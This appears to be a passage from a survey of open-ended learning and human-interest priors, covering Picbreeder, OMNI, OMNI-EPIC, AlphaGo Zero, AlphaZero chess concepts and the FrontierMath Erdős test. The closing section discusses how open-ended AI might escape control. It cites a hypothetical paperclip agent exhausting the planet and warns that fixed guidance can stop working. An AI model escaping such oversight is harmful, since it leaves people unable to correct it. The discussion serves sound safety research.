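Lehman and Stanley's first remedy, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards only behaviour that differs from what the search has produced before. It solved some deceptive mazes more often and faster than a search aimed at the exit, and with smaller neural networks. It keeps the first steps along the right route because they are new. But a maze has a limited number of places to end up, and in a richer world novelty search runs into the problem of trivial variations that Du and colleagues illustrated with furniture. The hope is that a search guided by human interest would keep the stepping stones and drop the trivial variations.

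### Breeding pictures

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes an online service of the same name. A user picks the images they like from a screen and gets a new screen of altered offspring. When satisfied, the user publishes an image, and anyone else can continue breeding from it, which matters because one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations in total. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports almost 10,000 published images from over 1,000 users after seven years.

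A small network of mathematical functions draws each image. It takes a point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's shade of grey. A change to the network can alter the whole image, so a feature like left-right symmetry can appear in a single step. The networks start tiny, and evolution adds to them over generations.

The users had no common goal, but they produced recognisable dolphins, cars, apples and a much-admired skull. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users picked these images because they liked them, and none of them was looking for a skull. Users who wanted a particular picture, such as a butterfly, often got frustrated, while beginners without a plan frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

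Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything and that the results fell well short of expert designers' work.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find six of those Picbreeder images again when given them as targets. They replaced the human chooser with a score for how closely a candidate matched the target in its shades of grey and the changes between neighbouring pixels. They kept the algorithm and the way of drawing images the same, but increased the population from 15 to 150 and let the search run for up to 30,000 generations. They made 20 attempts at each image.

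| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Connections in the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

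Picbreeder's users evolved the skull image in 74 generations of 15 images each, about 1,100 in total. No automated run came close to reproducing it, though each examined up to 4.5 million images.

Woolley and Stanley worry at least as much about the runs that succeeded. The new networks for the two simplest images had about four times as many connections as the originals. Scoring by resemblance rewards fixing one part of the picture at a time, so the network accumulates patches and never captures the rule behind the whole picture. That makes it a poor starting point for anything built on it later.

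The search's failure is hard to blame on the algorithm or the scoring. The algorithm had found these images before, and the scoring worked in 19 of 20 runs when the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and left only five weights to tune. Woolley and Stanley also argue that a better measure of resemblance would make things worse, because the early ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye and a more accurate measure would penalise them more heavily.

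The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect, because nobody had asked its users for a skull and so they could not fail to find one. Woolley and Stanley themselves say it is virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. They respond that such a system should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, which Picbreeder did. That seems a reasonable standard for open-ended learning, which is meant to keep producing new skills without a fixed final objective, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs a robot to do one particular job.

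It is also unclear how much human taste contributed to Picbreeder's result. People chose the pictures and had no shared objective, and either fact could explain the result. Running the same software with novelty search in place of human selection would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Woolley and Stanley did not do this. People also judge which pictures are interesting, so a process guided by their preferences was likely to do well by that standard.

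Matching pixels is a crude objective too. The Craftax curricula worked with explicit lists of prerequisites, and an objective that includes the right intermediate steps is much less likely to steer a search away from its goal. The stepping-stone argument applies to problems whose prerequisites nobody knows, and those are also the hardest problems to test it on.

### OMNI

Zhang and colleagues prompt a language model to judge which tasks people would find worth learning next, and call it a model of interestingness. They use it instead of a formula because they think every formula for interestingness so far has produced its own pathologies. People constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that text should have learned the difference. "Interesting" here means roughly worth learning and sufficiently different from what the agent can already do. OMNI's prompt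 includes the agent's record, whereas ELLM's described the scene in front of the agent but not what the agent had mastered.

OMNI combines this judgement with learning progress. At regular intervals during training it does the following:

1. It measures the agent's success rate on every task and corrects it for luck, using the success rate of an agent that acts at random.
2. It computes learning progress from fast and slow averages of the corrected rate, as Kanitscheider and colleagues did, using a function $f$ to stretch differences between low success rates.
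3. It turns learning progress into a sampling weight for each task, higher for tasks with more progress.
4. The language model sorts the tasks into interesting and boring.
5. OMNI multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001, so the agent almost never practises them, and rescales all the weights into probabilities.

The first two steps use these formulas, where $s$ is a measured success rate and $p_\theta$ is a constant set to 0.1:

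$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{random}}}{1 - s_{\text{random}}} \qquad f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)} \qquad LP = \lvert f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}}) \rvert$$

With these settings, a gap between 5% and 10% counts about 25 times as much as a gap between 85% and 90%. Early successes on a hard task are rare and give the agent little to learn from, so OMNI has the agent practice such tasks more.

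The correction for luck, which Zhang and colleagues added to the earlier method, keeps this stretching from understating progress on tasks the agent sometimes completes by accident. Suppose random actions complete a task 40% of the time, and the agent's two averages are 40% and 45%. Without the correction, $f$ maps both averages to values near mastery, and the learning progress is 0.02. With it, the averages become 0% and about 8%, and the learning progress is 0.45. In a shorter comparison on Crafter, agents trained with the correction learned more tasks.

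The sorting in step 4 works by elimination. OMNI puts the task with the highest success rate on the interesting list, then prompts the language model to pick out which remaining tasks are boring given that list. It removes those, adds the most successful task still left, and repeats this until every task is sorted. If "collect wood" comes first, the model rejects "collect 2 wood" up to "collect 10 wood", and the next addition might be "place table". A task therefore counts as interesting unless the model marks it as too similar to something already on the list. The model doesn't have to rank tasks or predict what learning one might lead to.

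For Crafter, the prompt to GPT-3 describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, names the tasks the player does well, and asks which of the others are interesting. In each of the prompt's three worked examples, the mastered task and its numerical variants get the answer "False" and everything else gets "True". The examples therefore demonstrate the same boredom with variants of mastered tasks that the main experiment tests.

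### What OMNI's agents learned

Zhang and colleagues simplified Crafter by removing hunger, enemies and the other survival rules. The agent received a named task and a reward of +1 for completing it. They treated the 15 non-survival tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, all numerical repeats such as "make 3 stone sword", and 1,023 impossible ones on which every attempt counts as a failure. The impossible tasks represent tasks far beyond an agent's current ability.

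BabyAI is a small grid world of rooms, keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each of its 1,364 tasks combines up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. The first two experiments ran for 100 million steps and the kitchen experiment for 1 million, with ten runs of each method. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen. The table gives medians.

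| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI agents learned more of both the interesting and the boring tasks than agents that practised whatever they were improving at. They learned roughly 68 of the 90 boring tasks, against about 46 for the other agents. This is a strong result because OMNI agents hardly practised the boring tasks. They most likely learned the repetitive ones while working towards harder tasks, since making a table or a furnace requires gathering the same material several times. The task names also share words, which may help skills carry over between tasks. OMNI still did better when the survival rules were restored, though that test had only three shorter runs per method.

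In BabyAI, OMNI agents doubled the number of tasks learned, but still learned fewer than 1% of all tasks. Most of the longer sequences were too hard for every method, so the result mainly shows that OMNI wasted less time on them.

In the kitchen, GPT-4 is given the tasks the agent does well and those it has tried and failed. It proposes three new tasks and writes the success conditions that a program checks. The prompt contains no worked examples. When an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and locating the coffee machine.

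The AI2-THOR results are harder to attribute to interest. The two baselines drew tasks from a random generator that could chain up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these tasks were too hard for an agent at that stage. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were both interesting and achievable, and the comparison did not include a method that proposed easy but dull ones. The researchers could also count successes only on tasks that had come up in training, because the full set is infinite. This measure favors methods that propose easier tasks.

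### How good the judge is

To check the language model's judgement, Zhang and colleagues wrote an oracle by hand that gives full weight to the tasks they consider interesting (the 15 tasks in Crafter and the single instructions in BabyAI) and 0.001 to the rest. OMNI did about as well as the oracle in both environments, with almost no statistically significant differences.

On the numerical repeats, a much simpler method matched GPT-3. The researchers replaced the language model with sentence embeddings, the kind of vectors ELLM uses to match captions with goals, and treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats of one another. GPT-3's result here is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because recognising that "collect 3 wood" resembles "collect 2 wood" doesn't take a sense of what people find interesting.

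The language model did significantly better than sentence embeddings once the boring tasks included combinations like "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". In this shorter test, agents learned 67 tasks with learning progress, 96 with OMNI and 101 with the oracle. Embeddings can score a long compound sentence as new, whereas a language model can infer that an agent able to do both parts has little to learn from doing them together. This result is the best evidence in the paper that the language model contributes something a distance measure cannot.

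A language model can also wrongly label a task boring by judging it as if the agent had a person's knowledge. In a third test, the researchers added synonyms such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled them boring, as a person would. But the agent had no knowledge of English, so it had to learn each wording separately. OMNI agents learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone, while the oracle reached 389. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the agent didn't know English, OMNI agents learned 393.

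The oracle is the researchers' own division of the tasks, so OMNI's success means that the language model's judgements about redundancy matched theirs. This result is useful and holds across several kinds of redundancy, but it falls short of the claim in Stanley and Lehman's book. Wood's value in Crafter is obvious from the recipes, and nothing in these experiments resembles the donut that led to the skull. Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest updating it with human feedback.

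### Worlds written in code

OMNI's agents learned in existing environments. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model create the environments too. Faldor and colleagues point out that natural evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, took billions of years. A system that could generate any possible environment would face the same enormous search space, and they want to use human interest to narrow it to something a computer can search.

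The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, starting from three task descriptions that the researchers supply. In each round it picks an archived task at random, retrieves the ones most similar to it, and gives them to a language model with instructions to write a description of a new task that is both learnable and interesting. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks rather than the most different ones so that the model can use them as stepping stones.

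Given a further prompt, the model turns the proposal into a Python program for a physics simulator. For a task like crossing a bridge with moving segments, the program puts the robot at the start of the bridge, moves the segments at every step, rewards progress across, and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code fails to compile, the model receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix it.

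Before any training begins, a second check compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if the language model judges that it is not interestingly new. This check is useful because the generator sees only part of the archive and can repeat a task already in it, and because language models are often better at judging a solution than at producing one. Faldor and colleagues compare this to research, where people get ideas from papers they have read and then search the literature to see whether the ideas are new.

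A task that passes goes to a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions, including turning, driving and jumping. Each task gets its own agent, which starts with the skills of the agent trained on the most similar solved task. Another piece of generated code checks whether the agent has succeeded. If not, the language model revises the environment, perhaps by simplifying the course or changing the reward, and training starts again. If the agent still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system archives the task as a failure, which helps the generator avoid tasks that are too hard.

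Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 rounds without it and assumed every task had been learned. The proposed tasks expanded from kicking balls into goals to delivering objects, crossing platforms and retrieving things from other rooms. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but many of the new ones had moving platforms, levers or obstacles.

Five shorter runs included real training. In the run described in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected 1. The archive was so small that there was little to repeat, so the run is a weak test of the check. It does show how the curriculum adapts. After one agent learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another learned to cross one with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross. After an agent failed to push a box to a spot on a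 moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that neither asked for interesting tasks in its prompts nor ran the second check. For the first of two measures, they turned each task's description and code into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, divided the space into a grid, and counted the squares each version filled. The full system filled significantly more squares than either of the others, with three runs per version and no real training.

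The second measure counts tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy, that agents eventually solve, and that a language model rates as interesting given the earlier ones. In five runs with training, the full system again scored highest, and its count kept rising until the runs ended. But this measure favors a system that asks a language model for interesting tasks, because a language model also judges which tasks are interesting. The grid is better evidence because it does not depend on judgments of interest, although tasks can differ in wording and code without being worth learning.

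In a study with 50 participants, the check for success matched people's judgments 72.7% of the time, so it has probably mislabelled some of the archive's successes and failures. The experiments also give no evidence that the growing collection of tasks produces a more capable general agent, because each agent is a specialist.

Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that the language model is recreating environments from its training data, though they looked online and found no copies. They suggest that with a growing archive of discoveries in its prompt, the model might make good judgements well beyond what people have written about. Stanley and Lehman's argument depends on something like this being true, but Faldor and colleagues leave the question open.

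### Judging states and scientific findings

The same kind of judge can also guide a search within a single problem. Go-Explore, an older exploration method, saves the states it discovers, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. It beat people at very hard Atari games, but programmers had to write rules for which states were promising and which counted as new. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a state might count as new if the player had reached a new location or held more keys. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) give these decisions to GPT-4, which chooses the saved state to return to, picks the next action, and judges whether a new state is "interestingly new" enough to save. They hope it will recognize valuable discoveries that programmers didn't anticipate. They then replaced each of GPT-4's decisions in turn with an unintelligent one. The table shows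 the share of problems solved in an arithmetic puzzle, a BabyAI task about placing objects side by side, and a text game about cooking.

| Version | Arithmetic puzzle | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three replaced | 61% | 4% | 0% |

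Choosing good actions matters most, and that is closer to ordinary competence than to a sense of what is interesting. Judging states still helps in the two longer games, although with only 25 attempts per game the size of the benefit is uncertain. The prompt defines an interesting state as a novel one that is relevant to the task or could lead to further stepping stones. Lu and colleagues therefore tested interest as a means to a known goal, whereas Picbreeder's users had no goal.

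Systems that automate science also need to choose what to pursue. In 2024, Cong Lu and others introduced The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research and has a language model rate its own research ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) cite The AI Scientist and OMNI in *Can we automatize scientific discovery in the cognitive sciences?*, which proposes a way to automate psychology. One language model would design experiments, a model trained to imitate human behaviour would play the participants, and another would write programs that explain the results. A critic would then score the combined output for interestingness and pass the score back to the designer.

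They propose the critic because standard statistical criteria favour whichever experiment best separates the competing explanations, even when the difference is of no theoretical interest. The critic would assess whether a finding is new to the system, whether its best explanation is simple, and whether it points to a principle that carries over to other tasks. They have not tested this, and they warn that the critic might reward theatrical novelty or that the designer might learn to produce superficial weirdness. They would therefore combine novelty with other criteria, such as robustness and the ability to explain several phenomena at once, and rerun the highest-scoring experiments with human participants.

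## The case that human judgement limits discovery

OMNI's language model can classify a task as boring based on its name and the agent's record, and OMNI-EPIC can discard a new world before any agent has trained in it. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that judging in advance like this limits what an agent can discover. They are criticizing language models that learn from human ratings, but the argument applies to any method in which a stand-in for human judgement determines what is rewarded.

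### Judging before and after the fact

The argument has five steps:

1. Much of the training of language models rewards whatever an expert considers good. The expert looks at the agent's answer, or picks the best of several, without waiting to see what happens when somebody acts on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement.
2. Such a reward measures the expert's opinion of an action and leaves out its effect.
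3. An agent that maximises the expert's opinion will therefore drop a strategy the expert underrates, even if the strategy works better.
4. A reward that comes from the environment, which they call a grounded reward, pays for whatever works, whether or not anyone expected it to.
5. Agents that are to go far beyond human knowledge therefore need grounded rewards.

Silver and Sutton use a cake as an example. An agent trained on experts' ratings of recipes they have only read learns to write recipes that sound good to experts. If it trains instead on reports from people who have eaten the cake, it can learn that an odd combination works. Those reports are also human judgements, but Silver and Sutton count them as grounded because people make them after the result and describe what happened.

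The methods in the previous sections differ in when judgement happens. ELLM relied heavily on prejudgement. Its agents earned the full reward for trying to mine grass, which yields nothing, because the language model had suggested it. In OMNI, the language model selects beforehand which tasks are worth practising, and the environment determines whether the agent has completed them. Picbreeder's users judged finished pictures, so a donut shape could survive although nobody had asked for one.

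Silver and Sutton's stronger claim, that agents trained in this human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", doesn't follow from the five steps. People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, and Faldor and colleagues relied on a similar gap when they had a language model check its own proposals. The agents are limited to the best idea the judge would recognise, which is worse than the best possible idea but can be much better than any the judge could produce.

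Their best argument for taking even this higher ceiling seriously is historical. An agent that had learned to reason from human thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Experts of each period would have rated the agent's answer highly. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments whose results did not depend on what experts believed.

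### Go, with and without human games

The evidence people usually cite comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo's 37th move in one game completely surprised Lee and the commentators. People still discuss the move as an example of knowledge found only in a machine.

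But AlphaGo had started from human judgement. One of its networks first trained to predict the moves of human experts, and only then improved through reinforcement learning. The program could still play a move that experts would not have considered, because it used the network's preferences only to decide where to look first. At each step of its search it examined the move $a$ with the highest value of

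$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gives move $a$ in position $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the continuations examined so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $N$ is the number of times the search has examined each move, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose $c$ is 1, a familiar move has a prior of 0.6 and an average result of 0.1, and a strange move has a prior of 0.01 and starts with a result of 0. The search examines only the familiar move at first. After about 200 examinations, the second term has grown to 0.14 for the strange move and shrunk to 0.04 for the familiar one, so the search tries the strange move. If that turns out to be worth 0.3, it gets nearly all the remaining attention. With a prior of exactly 0, the search would never have tried it. (The numbers are invented,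 but the formula is the one the later program AlphaGo Zero used, and AlphaGo's was almost identical.)

Human preferences can guide a search without limiting it, as long as no option gets a probability of zero and the results can override the preference. ELLM meets neither condition. It gives no reward for a goal the language model doesn't name, however often the agent achieves that goal. OMNI comes closer, because it still samples boring tasks at a thousandth of their normal weight.

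In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. For each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network alone would have made. The network then trained to imitate the result of its own search and to predict who would win. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the quantity it minimised was

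$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

where $z$ is the actual winner, $v$ the predicted winner, $\pi$ the search's move probabilities and $p$ the network's. Neither part depends on what a person would play.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached the highest Elo rating of all the programs compared.

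| Program | What it learned from people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Expert games, handcrafted features | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Expert games, handcrafted features | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Expert games, handcrafted features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Nothing beyond the rules | 5,185 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's 100–0 win over an earlier AlphaGo to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The score is weak evidence for that explanation, because the new program also had a better network. When the researchers trained the old and new network designs on identical data, a more modern type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points would by itself nearly guarantee a clean sweep.

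Two other comparisons are more informative. In the first, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. It chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time, a record, and at first played better than the self-taught network. The self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours, though it remained worse at predicting human moves. This is good evidence that imitating people limits how well a network can play. But the imitator never learned from winning or losing, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an agent starts from human judgement and then learns from results.

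AlphaGo Master had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept some handcrafted features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. Either the human games or the handcrafted features made Master weaker, but it still played far above the human level. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent cannot go beyond the knowledge it started from.

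AlphaGo Zero also lacked a rule that all earlier Go programs had, which stopped them from filling their own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a player has surrounded, and filling one's own is usually a bad mistake. AlphaGo Zero could play any legal move. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations nobody had known. It was slow to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can stretch across the whole board, which are among the first things human beginners learn. An agent in a simulator can still succeed if it learns things in an inefficient order. Learning without human knowledge is much harder with a real robot, or with the limited training runs in the Crafter experiments.

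### Chess ideas that people had not found

The limits of human judgement matter only if there is knowledge to discover beyond them. Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and then tested whether some of the best human players could learn what they found.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each they compared the line of play that the program chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line:

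$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ gives a direction that uses few parts of the network. The researchers treat each direction as a candidate concept that might explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another.

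The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activity from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

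Four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one slightly below, then worked on puzzles for three or four concepts each. They first looked for the best move unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally got new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
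|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The design implies 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so together they went from about 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player gained one. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so some of the gain might come from a general lesson, such as "be suspicious of the natural move". The student network did have such a comparison, and it learned the concept faster from the matching examples than from random ones.

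The individual positions are more persuasive than the averages. In one, the grandmaster made the natural move, bringing White's bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then retreated to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness justifies giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate win. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" afterwards. In another position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn beside its own king, and the grandmaster described the resulting play as "not natural". AlphaZero never had the rules of thumb that people learn, such as getting the king to safety early. Schut and colleagues suggest that these rules shape what people think is relevant in a position.

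This supports the strongest point in Silver and Sutton's argument. In the last stage, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. A reward based on their opinion would have pushed AlphaZero away from some of its best ideas, even though the grandmasters had thought of the moves. But the study also suggests that human judges can improve by seeing results, which would raise the limit they set on discovery. Players who had seen a dozen or so examples agreed with AlphaZero more often.

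The study by Schut and colleagues doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn. They discarded any concept they couldn't teach to a weaker network, so the grandmasters saw only concepts already selected for being teachable.

### Choosing what to win

In Go and chess, unlike in most of the world, the rules define winning, a program can easily check for it, and everyone who plays agrees to care about it. People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a way to score finished games. They also supplied the goal of winning, which centuries of players had already established as an interesting one.

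Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning in simulators mastered closed problems with a single, precise reward but did not carry over to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards, none of them well defined. Language models trained on human text could handle a far wider range of tasks, so researchers largely gave up the older approach.

Silver and Sutton's solution is to use signals the world already provides. They list dozens, including exam results, energy consumption, profit, likes, climate measurements and hunger, but somebody still has to decide which ones count. An agent that maximises likes will explore very differently from one that maximises exam results, and nothing in either signal shows which one to prefer. Silver and Sutton cite the hypothesis that one simple reward in a complex enough environment might produce broad intelligence, since achieving even a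 simple goal there takes many skills. They accept that it is not obvious people could direct such an agent.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" still gives people a role in setting the reward. It proposes that a user could state a goal such as "improve my fitness", which a neural network would turn into a reward built from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust that network over time. The agent would optimise measured signals, but the user's feedback would influence which signals count. This is close to a human-interest prior with a way to correct it. The paper's remaining objection is to people rating the agent's methods before seeing the results.

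Goals and methods often overlap in exploration, so distinguishing between them doesn't fully answer the objection to ELLM and OMNI. Collecting wood is a goal when the agent practises it and a method when the agent wants a pickaxe. Rejecting an intermediate goal because it looks pointless therefore has the same effect as rejecting a method, and if Stanley and Lehman are right about stepping stones, the intermediate goals that matter most will often look pointless. The objection has little force against a person who chooses only the final goal, but much more against a judge who also filters every intermediate step.

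### Erdős's questions and a machine's answers

In a recent test in mathematics, people chose the final goals and left every intermediate step to the machine. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of August 2026, 652 of the 1,217 problems were still open. The research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the ones he considered most significant and difficult, and turned the 68 conjectures he chose into a test for AI systems.

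Bloom filtered the problems by human interest. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, written with Adamczewski, he calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and had to interest many people in the field. He had earlier criticised using the full list to measure progress, because many of the problems AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The same complaint led Zhang and colleagues to mark "collect 3 wood" as boring.

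Judging the solutions, by contrast, involves no taste. A system succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved 5 with larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

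Two of those five answers were disproofs. One disproved a conjecture from a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The largest number in that set is 8, which is half of $2^4$. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra showed that it can be made as small as one likes.

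On another problem, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of graph existed, and Astra proved that it does not. If the test had rewarded only proofs of what the experts expected, both results would have failed. It rewarded any proof the checker accepted, so human interest influenced the choice of questions but not the answers.

These results are only partial evidence against Silver and Sutton. Astra, like other language models, learned from human text, but such models usually also train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the results can't separate the two influences. Silver and Sutton's own example, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, had a similar mix of training. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more with the help of a proof checker. Both cases fit a milder version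 of Silver and Sutton's thesis, in which human knowledge is a useful starting point and the checker supplies what human knowledge lacks.

By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A low score in September was therefore a poor guide to what language models could solve by the end of October.

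None of this shows whether a machine could choose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a proof, is often much harder than proving it. Astra must have found some useful intermediate statements for itself, because nobody gave it any. That doesn't show whether it could have looked at the whole of number theory and picked out something like Erdős's first problem, and a proof checker can't test that ability.

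### Control, and what people can recognise

Two replies to Silver and Sutton accept that human judgement limits discovery. The first is that people may want the limit. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that open-ended search might design new neural networks, new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, artificial general intelligence. They ask whether its creativity "can be productively and predictably controlled". A preference for what people find worthwhile looks like one possible form of control, since it keeps an agent exploring things that people at least partly understand.

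Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. They propose changing the reward when people show concern, for example before a paperclip-making agent has used up the planet, but add that this is not guaranteed to work.

A fixed prior gives limited control over an open-ended system. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that such a system changes as it runs, so guidance that suited it early on may stop working, and concludes that people would have to keep updating that guidance. Filtering for what people find interesting also doesn't filter out harm, because people find plenty of dangerous things interesting. Interesting discoveries are rarely harmful in a game like Crafter, but they could be in a system that designs other AI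 systems.

The other reply is about what "discovery" means. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if its outputs are novel, meaning surprising given what came before, and learnable, meaning the observer can predict them better after seeing more of the history. Television static is always surprising but never gets easier to predict, so it isn't open-ended. Neither is a program that repeats one solved game, because its output stops being surprising.

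On this definition, a system can be open-ended for one person and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero learning Go. Its moves become novel to an average player earlier in training than to an expert, but at some point the average player can no longer learn to improve by studying them. The system remains open-ended only while its observer can learn from it. On this view, Schut and colleagues extended the period during which chess programs count as open-ended for people by turning AlphaZero's play into puzzles. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree, and whether a system could be its own observer.

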